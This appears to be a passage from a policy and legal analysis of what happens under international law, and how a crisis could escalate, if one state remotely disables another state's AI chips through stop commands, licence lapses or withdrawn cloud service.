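| If A's shutdown is | B may lawfully respond with |
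|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful | Retorsion |
| A breach of sovereignty or an illegal intervention | Retorsion and countermeasures |
| A use of force, but not an armed attack | The same, in most governments' view |
| An armed attack | All of these, and force if it is necessary and proportionate |

### Sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. Governments disagree about whether a foreign state violates it just by getting into those computers. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts them into three camps. France and the 55 members of the African Union treat any unauthorised access as a violation, whatever its effects. Most Western states also require some harm, such as physical damage, a loss of function or interference with the work of government. Britain doesn't accept that international law yet contains a separate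 rule on sovereignty in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

China's stated view is close to the French one. According to CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)* (2021), it counts unauthorised penetration of another state's networks, and disruption of its infrastructure, among the possible violations. (CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects governments' statements on these questions.)

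A stop command acts on equipment on B's soil without B's permission, so France and China would presumably call it a violation. States that require harm might agree because the chips stop working, but their view could depend on how long the chips are off. In the Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, the experts could agree only that a "relatively permanent" loss of function was enough, according to Just Security's *France's Major Statement on International Law and Cyber*. Nobody has settled whether six weeks would qualify.

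A licence lapse is harder to fit into these rules, because A sends nothing to B's systems and does not enter them. B would do best to rely on the French wording in CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, which extends the rule to "any effects produced on French territory by digital means" by a foreign state. B could say that a digital lock had produced such an effect, and A could reply that the licence had simply expired. B's case is weakest against a withdrawal of service, at least when A closes accounts on servers in its own territory.

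Kurosaki points out that the American position has a drawback, because a victim has no right to take countermeasures against an intrusion that breaks no rule. An American government that sent a stop command to Chinese data centres and called it lawful would struggle to object if Beijing did the same to Chinese-made equipment in the United States.

### Intervention

A state intervenes illegally when it coerces another state over something that state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. A's purpose therefore matters more than the number of chips it disables. If A offers to restore B's 40 units in return for concessions, it is plainly trying to force a decision. Supporters of locks like them partly because they make such an offer possible, but the offer could also make the shutdown illegal. A could answer that charge if B were running an illegal blockade,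 because no state is entitled to decide to break the law.

A might instead make no demands and only try to slow B's AI down. Two American law professors consider a similar case in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, where they summarise their work on sabotaging China's AI. They conclude that the United States could corrupt China's AI training data without using force and, if it designed the operation carefully, without intervening illegally. The operation might be illegal if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected right. The professors don't advocate such sabotage, and they have in mind operations that are more precise and limited than stopping two-fifths of a country's AI computing.

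A has a helpful precedent for withdrawing service. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the ban on intervention. But the court also found that the embargo broke a treaty of friendship between the two countries, so A would need to check its treaties with B before closing any accounts.

### Use of force and the "scale and effects" test

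The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states. Its drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, so ordinary economic pressure falls outside it. If disabling a rival's chips isn't a use of force, threatening to do it isn't an illegal threat of force either.

Most governments that have addressed the question judge a cyber operation by its consequences. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, trace the usual test, "scale and effects", to the same 1986 judgment. Scale is how much harm the operation does, and effects are the kind of harm. A cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that counts as one. Hacking a railway so that two trains collide clearly meets this test, because the result is the same as if someone had blown up the track.

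Disabling a chip does not cause the kind of harm a bomb does. To judge whether such an operation is a use of force, governments are likely to consider the factors listed in the Tallinn Manual. Severity is the only one that can settle the question alone. The others include how quickly and directly the harm follows, how intrusive the operation is, whether it has a military character, and whether states normally regard that kind of act as lawful. A stop command is quick, direct and intrusive, so it looks more like force than a lapse, which takes weeks and involves no intrusion, even if B loses the same 40 units either way. Closing a cloud account looks least like force, because states restrict trade all the time.

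Governments disagree on whether loss of function without physical damage can ever be enough. The table draws on Schmitt and Pakkam and on the statements in CCDCOE's *Use of force*.

| State | Can an operation be a use of force without physical damage? |
|---|---|
| United States | Stresses death, injury and significant destruction, but decides case by case |
| Israel | Bases its test on physical harm, but may look again as practice develops |
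| Italy | Controversial, though there is an argument for it |
| France | Possible, depending on the circumstances, target and intended effects |
| Ireland | Yes, for example if it significantly impairs critical infrastructure |
| Norway | Possible, if it causes widespread economic effects and destabilisation |
| China | Has set out no test, and urges prudence |

Italy argues that loss of function should count because modern societies depend so heavily on computers that a state can now interrupt essential services without breaking anything, and a definition that ignored this would miss some of the worst things one state can do to another. The argument against is that the drafters chose a narrow definition, and a wider one could give more governments a pretext for war. Finland, which hasn't decided whether severe economic harm counts, stresses that the Charter exists to prevent armed conflict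 from escalating.

State practice so far supports the narrower view. According to CCDCOE, as of 2022 no victim of a non-destructive cyber operation had suggested that the operation was a use of force.

French officials say, for example, that penetrating military systems to compromise France's defences could be a use of force. By that standard, A might be using force if its stop command disabled the chips B's navy uses to find ships, but might not be if it disabled ten times as many chips running chatbots.

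### The power-grid case

The closest worked example is CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, part of an online collection of hypothetical cases called the Cyber Law Toolkit. One state's spies hide remote-control equipment in computers that another state's electricity company has ordered. When relations deteriorate, the spies use it to cut power to tens of thousands of homes, some for days, and technicians have to restart the network by hand. The outage causes economic damage but no injuries or physical damage.

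According to the analysis, it is doubtful that this is a use of force, and the lack of destruction counts strongly against calling it an armed attack. Whether it violates sovereignty is described as controversial, and whether it counts as intervention would depend on the spies' purpose. The analysis also concludes that no separate rule protects critical infrastructure. A group of UN experts agreed in 2015 that states "should not" damage such infrastructure in breach of their existing obligations, but that norm was voluntary and created no new law.

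A secret stop command in B's chips would be very similar, including the tampering before delivery. If cutting off people's electricity for days is probably not force, stopping their AI services probably isn't either. The comparison supports A's position less if the shutdown lasts for months. It also supports B's position less if A declared the lock before the sale, because the electricity company in the scenario did not know what it was buying.

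The legal answer could change if hospitals relied on the disabled chips. CCDCOE's analysis recognises that patients could die if a hospital lost power, and they could also die if B's hospitals ran emergency scans or ventilators through a data centre whose chips were locked. CCDCOE's *National position of the United States of America (2021)* (2021) treats a cyber operation that "proximately" causes death as a likely use of force, and says that coercive interference with a state's ability to protect public health could be illegal intervention.

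The method of disabling the chips affects who is to blame for any deaths. A stop command might give doctors no warning. A lapse gives B's government up to 30 days to move the hospitals' work to other chips, and if the government gives those chips to an AI lab instead, A can argue that B caused the deaths. Closing a hospital's cloud account overnight looks like a trade measure but could be as deadly as a stop command.

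### Armed attack and self-defence

A state may use force in self-defence if it suffers an armed attack. The International Court of Justice has reserved that term for the gravest uses of force, and most governments that have addressed the issue agree. The United States holds instead that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence, which Schmitt and Pakkam call an outlier position. For American lawyers, then, whether the shutdown justified self-defence would depend almost entirely on whether it was a use of force at all.

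By contrast, France has gone furthest in treating economic harm as a possible armed attack. It says that a cyberattack causing "considerable physical or economic damage" could qualify, for example if it paralysed large parts of the country's activity. Singapore says the same of a long outage of its critical infrastructure. Losing 40 units would hurt B, but its banks, factories and power stations would mostly keep running unless they depended on the chips in ways nobody had planned for.

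France also says that an operation is less likely to be an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible. This seems to help A, which can easily reverse a licence lapse by renewing the licence. But B can't reverse it, and its lawyers could fairly object that damage isn't reversible for the victim if only the attacker can undo it. France doesn't say in its statement whose ability to reverse the damage counts.

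Even after an armed attack, the victim may use only as much force as it needs to end the attack. In the power-grid scenario, the victim learned who was responsible only after the power came back, when the attack was already over. B's chips, by contrast, would stay off for as long as A refused to sign licences. But B would still have to explain how firing missiles at A would get its chips working again, since destroying A's licensing servers would remove the source of the licences they need.

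**B's right to use force would probably depend much more on the blockade than on the chips.** The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes a naval blockade of another state's ports. If A's ships were blockading B, B might have a right of self-defence before A disabled any chips. France and Singapore would also consider a cyber operation together with any physical attack it accompanied. Disabling the chips would matter most in law if it came before any shooting or blockade.

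### If a war has already begun

During a war, "attack" has another meaning. The laws of war define it as any act of violence against the enemy. While an armed attack gives the victim a right to fight back, classing an act as an "attack" in this second sense helps B by limiting what the attacker may do. The attacker must not aim at civilians or civilian property, or cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it expects.

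Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation that disables its target without physically damaging it is an attack under the laws of war. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) reports that 36 states had published their views on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025, and that 32 of them had discussed the laws of war. Denmark, Israel and Peru require physical damage, while France, Germany, Japan and several others also count loss of function, according to CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*. The International Committee of the Red Cross also counts loss of function.

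Suppose 5 of B's 40 locked units run its navy's systems and the other 35 serve civilians. On the wider view, A may aim only at the 5, and must weigh any harm to civilians from stopping them. On the narrower view, the shutdown isn't an attack, so A would have much more freedom to stop the other 35, though it would still have to take constant care to spare civilians. It also couldn't needlessly prevent hospitals from doing their work, a limit the United States accepts for cyber operations.

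France counts a temporary or reversible shutdown as an attack only if the victim has to do something to restore the system, such as replace a part or reinstall a network. If a chip's licence lapsed, B would only have to load a new one once A agreed to sign it. A could therefore argue that a lock B cannot repair is less of an attack than a virus B's engineers could remove in a weekend, though I doubt that French officials intended this.

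### What the buyer agreed to

A lapse, unlike a stop command, is an omission, so it can break international law only if A had a duty to act. CCDCOE's *Note on the structure of articles* explains that a state is responsible for an omission that breaches one of its international obligations. B would therefore have to show that A had an international obligation to provide the signature.

If Nvidia promised a Chinese company four years of renewals and stopped after one, the company could sue for breach of contract, but the breach alone usually wouldn't mean that the United States had violated international law. A trade treaty would be more useful to B. World Trade Organization rules restrict export bans, but they have an exception for security measures taken during an "emergency in international relations", and a naval blockade would be a good example of such an emergency.

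A would also argue that B had agreed to the arrangement. A Pentagon speech quoted in CCDCOE's *National position of the United States of America (2020)* (2020) says that the ban on intervention doesn't cover acts within the limits of a state's consent. This argument holds only if the state itself consented. A private data centre can't waive its government's rights by accepting a contract. A's position would be stronger if B's government had bought the chips, or had read the terms and approved the imports.

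The limits of the consent matter just as much. A contract might let the key holder refuse renewal if a chip has been smuggled. If A used that clause to stop lawfully bought chips during a blockade, it would go beyond what B accepted. A contract that let A refuse for any reason would protect A better, but few governments would let their data centres sign one. A could not claim consent for a hidden lock, because B can't consent to a lock it doesn't know about.

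### How A could justify a shutdown

A's simplest defence is that the shutdown was retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, and so needed no justification. According to CCDCOE's *Retorsion*, the Netherlands explicitly counts cutting off another state's access to servers on one's own territory as retorsion, unless a treaty guarantees that access. Closing B's accounts at data centres inside A fits that description almost exactly. For B's 20 rented units in other countries, the host governments would have to cut off access themselves or let A's companies do it.

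If the shutdown did break a rule, A could try to defend it as a countermeasure. This would work only if B had first broken an obligation it owed to A. A generally has to tell B to stop, and must direct its response only at B. The response must be proportionate and must not involve force. It must aim to bring B back into compliance and end once B complies. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, says a state should, as far as possible, choose measures that let it resume its own obligations afterwards.

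Licences suit several of these conditions. If B had illegally seized one of A's merchant ships, A could refuse licences for 4 units rather than 40, and sign them when B released the ship. A chip that permanently destroys itself when its licence expires would be much harder to justify. The duty to warn B is more of a problem for A, because B could use the time to collect renewals or disconnect its data centres. The United States and France hold that a state may skip the warning when it must act urgently to protect its rights.

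A's case would be weaker if B were blockading A's ally instead of A itself. France says that only the injured state may take countermeasures, which would rule A out, while Estonia says that states may take them collectively. A government planning to use chip locks on an ally's behalf would want to know which view its allies hold.

A could also claim self-defence if B's blockade amounted to an armed attack on A. If self-defence allowed A to sink B's ships, it would be strange for it not to allow A to disable B's chips. Buchan argues in *Non-Forcible Measures and the Law of Self-Defence* that the right covers peaceful measures too, and notes that some states justified sanctions on Argentina this way during the 1982 Falklands War. Most international lawyers disagree and would apply the rules on countermeasures.

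### Whether a company's act is the government's act

These rules apply to states, but a company would probably be the one to stop renewing the licences. The company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the government's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the government later adopts the conduct as its own. If the government holds the key itself, it cannot argue that the act was the company's.

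A state's responsibility is fairly easy to establish when it gives a formal order. The Commerce Department is part of the US government, so its letter to Anthropic in June 2026 was an act of the state. If the letter had broken an international obligation, the US government could not have blamed Anthropic for obeying it. But Anthropic also cut off Americans, which the order didn't require, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). If A told a chip company to stop B's chips and the company also stopped some in friendly countries by mistake, A's responsibility for those chips would be less clear.

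Informal pressure is harder to judge. An official might hint that a company's next export licence depended on its cooperation, or a chief executive might cut B off out of patriotism. A state isn't responsible for a company's decision just because the company is based in its territory. B could still complain that A had let its territory be used to harm B. France accepts a general duty to prevent illegal cyber operations from its territory, and China claims a broader one. The United States denies any general duty but says a state must take reasonable steps once notified of the harm.

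B wouldn't have to prove any of this in court before responding. The American statement says that a victim acts as "its own judge of the facts" and must be reasonable, but doesn't need absolute certainty and has no obligation to publish its evidence. If a chip company stopped B's licences in the middle of a blockade and A's government denied any involvement, B could reasonably disbelieve the denial.

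### A lawful act can still start a war

Governments don't always use the legal label that fits. Stuxnet physically damaged Iranian centrifuges, and many lawyers think it was a use of force, but according to the Lieber Institute no state has said so. Public rhetoric can also be stronger than the law clearly supports. An opinion piece in Beijing Review (2025), a Chinese state magazine, called American cyber operations "digital invasions" while accepting that lawyers still debate when such operations count as force.

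B's leaders could go further and respond to a shutdown with weapons, even if A's leaders had sound advice that letting a licence lapse was only retorsion, which is lawful. In the summer of 1941, for example, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. It had ended its commercial treaty with Japan the year before, so it was legally free to stop the trade. Japan's leaders concluded that they had to seize oil elsewhere before their reserves ran out, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor.

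## How the rival would read it, and how the crisis could escalate

Japan's leaders knew who had cut off their oil and what Washington wanted in return for restoring it. If State B's chips suddenly stopped working, its leaders might not know who had disabled them or what that state wanted. They could easily misjudge what State A was doing.

### Four ways to read a shutdown

B's leaders could see the shutdown as a sanction meant to hurt B until they give way, or as a warning, in which A shows a little of what it can do and then waits. They could see it as sabotage if A seemed to want to set back B's AI and to have no interest in a deal. Or they could see it as the first move of a war, with A blinding B's forces before attacking them.

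| Clue | Sanction | Warning | Sabotage | First move of a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After a public dispute | Early in a crisis | Just before B finishes an important AI model | As A's forces get into position |
| Secrecy | A announces it | A tells B privately | A denies it | A says nothing |
| Breadth | Most commercial chips | A few chips | The leading AI lab's chips | Military chips, and perhaps communications too |
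| Reversibility | A can restore the chips | A restores them within days | A destroys them if it can | Hardly matters |
| Harm to B's forces | Little | None | Little | Severe |
| Terms for restoration | Public | Private | None | None |

A real shutdown would probably mix these clues. A might stop all 40 of B's locked units to pressure B's economy, without knowing that B's navy used five of them to find ships in satellite images. A's ministers would think they had only imposed a sanction, when they had also made B's navy lose sight of A's fleet.

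B could also infer intent from how the chips were disabled. A government about to attack would be unlikely to begin by letting 30-day licences expire one by one. B could therefore rule out an imminent attack more easily after a gradual lapse than after a stop command.

Leaders also interpret events through what they already believe about a rival. Healey and Snyder (2026) argue in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* that each side in a cyber conflict considers its own moves acceptable and the other's treacherous. They cite an American intelligence assessment that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly because he thought Washington was behind the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal. Given such suspicion, A can't count on B to believe a press release saying the shutdown is only a sanction.

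### How one step could lead to the next

The most immediate danger is that B expects a strike to follow. Gartzke and Lindsay describe a purported Cold War programme called CANOPY WING, known from documents that an East German spy obtained. It included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack, so that Moscow couldn't retaliate. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have done this without also planning to destroy the Soviet nuclear forces, because the Soviets would soon have restored communications. B's generals could reason the same way about a shutdown that affected their own systems.

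Harm to military systems matters so much because it can make waiting more dangerous, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose B would lose 60 by striking first, whether or not A was planning to strike. If B waits, it loses 10 from the shutdown if A does not strike, and 100 in total if A does. B then does better to wait unless it thinks the chance of a strike is above 56 per cent. But if the shutdown has also disabled B's early-warning systems, so that B would lose 150 in a surprise attack, the threshold falls to 36 per cent.

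Gartzke and Lindsay think a country that discovers its systems are compromised might conclude that it is weaker than it thought and make concessions rather than go to war.

B would also worry about losing its own means of hitting back. If its hackers had hidden access to A's ports or power grid, A's security teams would start looking for it as soon as B's chips stopped. As in the timing model, B would have reason to use that access over a smaller matter than it otherwise would, because it might soon lose it. This applies mainly to cyber weapons, since B could still ban mineral exports a month later. Even checking that the access still worked could be dangerous. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) warns that a state may mistake a rival's cyber espionage for preparation for an attack and strike first.

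B's leaders might not be sure that anyone had stopped the chips on purpose. In an ordinary week, they might think an accident ten times as likely as a deliberate shutdown, which would put the chance that A did it at about 9 per cent. During a blockade, a deliberate shutdown might be 500 times as likely as before, while accidents would be no more common. They would then put the chance that A caused the same failure at about 98 per cent.

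A rival whose chips stopped working in a crisis would usually be right to conclude that the shutdown was deliberate, but a faulty update could also cause one. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If a bad firmware update disabled Nvidia chips in China during a crisis over Taiwan, the Chinese government would be unlikely to believe it was an accident.

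The last mechanism is fear of permanent defeat. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that states which expect the winner of an AI race to dominate them have a reason to go to war before anyone wins, especially if the leading state can't convincingly promise not to use its advantage. A shutdown could make war seem more urgent to B, because B would fall further behind while A continued.

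Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would allow complete domination. The shutdown might also set B back only about five weeks, as estimated earlier. But B's decision would depend on what its leaders believed at the time, and their own scientists might be telling them that the next few weeks would decide everything. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high in a world where states use threats of sabotage to restrain each other's AI, an arrangement much like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

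### Does the 1941 oil embargo fit?

In 2023, the investor Ray Dalio compared American chip controls to the oil embargo on Japan, saying "Chips is like oil back then" (Fortune, 2023).

The comparison with Japan in 1941 is good in some ways. Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States and had enough in storage for 18 to 24 months of normal use. Its navy was 70 per cent as large as the American one in 1941, but its planners expected that figure to fall to 30 per cent by 1944. Japan's leaders did not expect to win a long war. They chose to fight because they thought their chances would only get worse, and because they would not accept Washington's terms, which included withdrawing from China.

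Before Pearl Harbor, the State Department thought Japan was too economically vulnerable ever to risk a war, the historian Michael Barnhart says in ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*. A's officials could make the same mistake if they assumed that a country so dependent on their chips would have to give in.

The way the embargo began is an even closer parallel to a chip lock. In July 1941, President Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing to Japan under export licences and tighten the supply now and then. But officials who wanted a harder policy controlled the licences and Japan's frozen funds, and they refused every Japanese application. Roosevelt found out after returning from his August meeting with Churchill, and let the decision stand. A's leaders might likewise order a partial lapse of the chip licences and discover weeks later that their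 licensing office had stopped signing any licences.

The analogy is much weaker on what the victim stood to lose and could gain by fighting. Without oil, Japan's warships would eventually have stopped moving, whereas B would keep 60 units of computing and its whole navy. Japan could also hope to replace the oil by conquering the Dutch East Indies, while B couldn't easily capture a supply of advanced chips, because the factories need foreign machines, parts and engineers to keep running. But B could destroy factories that A relied on. If B's leaders feared permanent defeat, they might settle for a war that left both sides short of chips.

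Japan had also been fighting in China for four years and was allied with Nazi Germany, so the embargo was far from the only cause of the war. The historian Robert Butow argues in the US National Archives' Prologue Magazine that archival research does not support blaming Roosevelt's asset freeze and diplomatic proposals for Tokyo's decision to go to war. And Japan did not face a nuclear-armed enemy.

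The US chip controls introduced in 2022 are a partial test of how China might react to a shutdown. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) call the controls an "economic bomb", but China has not gone to war over them. That offers some reassurance, though a shutdown would go further by disabling chips China already has, as if the United States had drained Japan's oil reserves in 1941 as well as cutting off new supplies.

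### What B could do in return

The best-documented way for B to respond is to ban mineral exports. In December 2024, one day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to it of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in products such as chips, optical equipment and ammunition. China suspended the ban about a year later during a trade truce. B could impose or lift such a ban within a day, but A might have enough of the minerals in storage to get through a short crisis.

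B could also seize the property of A's companies. In 2023 Russia took control of local businesses belonging to Fortum, Uniper, Danone and Carlsberg, after Western governments froze Russian assets. China has generally been more careful, because it wants foreign investment. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, but did not take over Micron's Chinese operations. Seizures are harder to undo than export bans, and they would scare away companies from countries that had no part in the dispute.

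States have used cyber operations in many crises. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019), by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, gives two examples in which a cyber operation took the place of military force. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in 2015, Russia responded with economic threats and attacks that flooded Turkish websites with traffic. The United States used a limited cyber operation against Iran in 2019 after Iran shot down an American drone. China may have prepared for something more serious. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had broken into US energy, water and transport networks, apparently so they could disrupt those networks in a crisis.

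In March 2026 Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to damage one in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* judges it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it wanted to find out how the facilities supported enemy military and intelligence work. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* reports that Iran later named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, as legitimate targets and singled out the planned Stargate UAE data centre.

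These attacks suggest that B would consider data centres fair targets once shooting had started. They don't show that a country would answer a silent shutdown with missiles, because the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran by then. Iran hit American companies' buildings in neighbouring countries, not in the United States. B might do the same, hoping that A would see this as less serious than an attack on A's territory.

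### The case that escalation is unlikely

A shutdown wouldn't produce images of bodies or craters, so B's leaders might face less pressure to retaliate than after an air strike. They could also respond in several ways without using force. If both countries had nuclear weapons, both would have an overwhelming reason to be careful. Several experiments support this view.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, writing for Good Authority, describe a survey of almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person read about an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States, carried out by hacking, air strikes or nuclear weapons, with harm ranging from mild to catastrophic. People were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack even when the death toll was similar. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent supported air strikes in response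 to a cyberattack, compared with 55 per cent for a conventional attack and 62 per cent for a nuclear one.

Jensen and Valeriano compared countries using a YouGov survey of about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel, conducted in the winter of 2018–19. Respondents advised an imaginary country, Green, in a crisis with Purple, a nuclear-armed rival that claimed the same territory. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of four versions of the crisis, which differed in whether it began with a cyber incident and whether Green could choose a cyber response.

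| Respondents | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

Escalation was the least popular choice in every country, and a cyber incident at the start made little difference to how often people chose it, except in Russia. If anything, having a cyber response available seemed to calm people down. Russians with that option chose to de-escalate more often, and Americans with it were less likely to choose a show of military force. A might therefore be safer if B could retaliate against A's computers.

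The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports a similar result from an earlier survey of 800 people. Of those surveyed, 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent wanted to escalate with cyberattacks. In related games, players playing Beijing tended to gather intelligence, lobby diplomatically and wait.

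Schneider studied war games played between 2011 and 2016 and found that American officials were also cautious, using offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Schneider describes one exception, in which a risk-taking leader launched cyberattacks early and followed them with a large conventional offensive. This suggests that how cautious a state is depends heavily on its leader. If governments normally wait until fighting has started to use such operations, B could take a sudden shutdown by A as a sign that fighting is about to start.

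### Why losing a nation's computing may be different

None of these experiments tested how people would respond if a rival switched off two-fifths of their country's AI computing and might keep it off for months. Kreps and Schneider tested attacks far deadlier than the shutdown, but their respondents were deciding how to punish an attack, whereas B's leaders would be under continuing pressure and would have to decide whether force could end it or prevent something worse.

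The people in the surveys also had little at stake. They answered once, no rival responded to their choices, and nobody told them that their country might permanently lose a technological race. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes research by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave which found that Americans' support for retaliation depends heavily on how much harm a cyberattack does and who launched it. Both factors would increase support for retaliation if a hostile superpower disabled thousands of chips during a blockade.

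The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, argues that these surveys were not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a military crisis, so claims that they do are extrapolations. Healey and Snyder similarly argue that great powers have avoided attacking each other directly by any means in recent decades, so their restraint in cyberspace may reflect a fairly peaceful period. If so, that restraint could disappear in the kind of crisis in which A would consider using a lock.

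**The experiments are good evidence that people don't automatically answer a cyberattack with bombs, but weak evidence about a long national shutdown in the middle of a military confrontation.**

### Two versions of the same crisis

Suppose B's navy is blockading one of A's allies, and A wants relief ships to get through. On the tenth day, A can either send a covert stop command or announce that it will let some licences lapse.

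In the covert version, all 40 locked units stop at two in the morning. B's engineers soon notice that chips from other suppliers still work. B's president calls A's president, who denies any involvement. Because of that denial, A can't offer terms for restoring the chips, and B can't ask for them.

By morning, B's navy has lost its ship-finding system, so it has spread out its vessels and put its missile crews on alert. A's satellites detect this. A knows it has no plan to attack, so it sees B's precautions as preparations for an attack and puts its own forces on alert. B takes that as proof that its precautions were justified. On the second day, B's hackers shut down two of A's ports before A can find and remove their access.

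This still might not end in war. If B's engineers can move the navy's computing work to B's own chips within a week, its admirals can track A's fleet again and the worst of the fear should pass. The first few days are the most dangerous, because B knows the least then and has had no time to adapt.

In the announced version, A publishes a list of civilian data centres that house 10 of the 40 units. It says it will stop renewing their licences that day, exempt hospitals, and resume renewals as soon as relief ships can pass. The licences expire evenly over 30 days.

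| | Covert stop command | Announced partial lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Units B loses on the first day | 40 | 0.3 |
| Units B has lost after 15 days | 40 | 5 |
| Effect on B's navy | Loses its ship-finding system | None |
| What B knows about A's aim | Nothing | The published terms |
| B's likely first response | Puts its forces on alert | Restricts trade |
| How B can get its chips back | It has no way to know | By letting relief ships through |

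B would still be furious. It would probably ban some mineral exports, and it might worry that A would stop the other 30 units next. Public terms would also make it embarrassing for B to give in, so A could help by keeping part of the deal private, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis when it secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey. But B would have weeks to negotiate and little reason to think an attack was coming that night.

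The announced lapse is safer largely because it is weaker. After 15 days B has lost only 5 per cent of its computing, which may not be enough to change its mind about the blockade. If A's leaders wanted a quick military effect, they would be tempted by the covert version, but that requires a stop command built into the chips. A lock that works only through gradual licence lapses would therefore rule out this more dangerous option.

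### Whether an unused switch makes a crisis more dangerous

A switch could affect a crisis even if A never used it. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a relevant war game, though it concerned nuclear weapons rather than AI chips. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose neighbour had seized a disputed region. Some teams were told that they had a secret way to disable the neighbour's nuclear command system. Others were told that the neighbour could disable theirs, and the rest were told both or neither.

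The vulnerable teams didn't rush to strike first. Many said their weakness made them more cautious, because they weren't sure their weapons would work. The teams with a secret way in took more risks, and in the more intense of two scenarios, they were the only ones to use nuclear weapons. Of those with no weakness of their own, 21 per cent did so, compared with 11 per cent of those that were also vulnerable.

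For chips, this suggests that A's confidence in its switch could be more dangerous than B's fear of it. A's leaders might take a harder line over the blockade because they thought they could always turn off B's computers if things went badly. They might be wrong, because they couldn't have tested whether B's engineers could defeat the switch.

Some vulnerable teams, however, gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or handed the decision to a machine, so that the neighbour couldn't prevent retaliation. B would have less reason to do this over AI chips. But if its forces relied on locked chips for warning or communications, it might let local commanders fire without waiting for orders, and one of them could start a war by mistake.

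If A has declared the switch, B can keep its military systems on other chips from the start, and a shutdown during a crisis will then look less like preparation for an attack. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) defines a stable system as one in which a push in one direction sets off forces that push back. B's precautions would be such a force because they would make the switch less dangerous over time.

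B can't take precautions against a hidden switch it doesn't suspect, and the worst time to find one would be during the blockade, because B's engineers couldn't tell whether A had put it there years ago as insurance or was about to use it. But discovery isn't always disastrous. Jensen and Valeriano note that in 2019 the United States revealed it had planted malware in Russia's power grid as a deterrent, and no war followed, although the two countries weren't in a naval standoff at the time.

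B might deter A from using the switch by threatening to retaliate. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a game, Tantalus, in which players chose an action, heard any threats from their rivals, and could then change their minds. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were as likely to stop a planned cyber operation as a conventional attack. But players made threats much less often against cyber operations, apparently because they regarded these operations as inevitable. If B never says how it would respond to a shutdown, A may find out only after ordering one.

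B could also react badly if it wrongly believed its chips had been disabled remotely. China already suspects Nvidia's chips, so an ordinary failure in a crisis could cause much of the same alarm as a real shutdown. Nvidia would do better to send Chinese engineers a working repair within hours than to keep denying that it had built a kill switch, because denials wouldn't prove its innocence. The US government would have to allow the repair.
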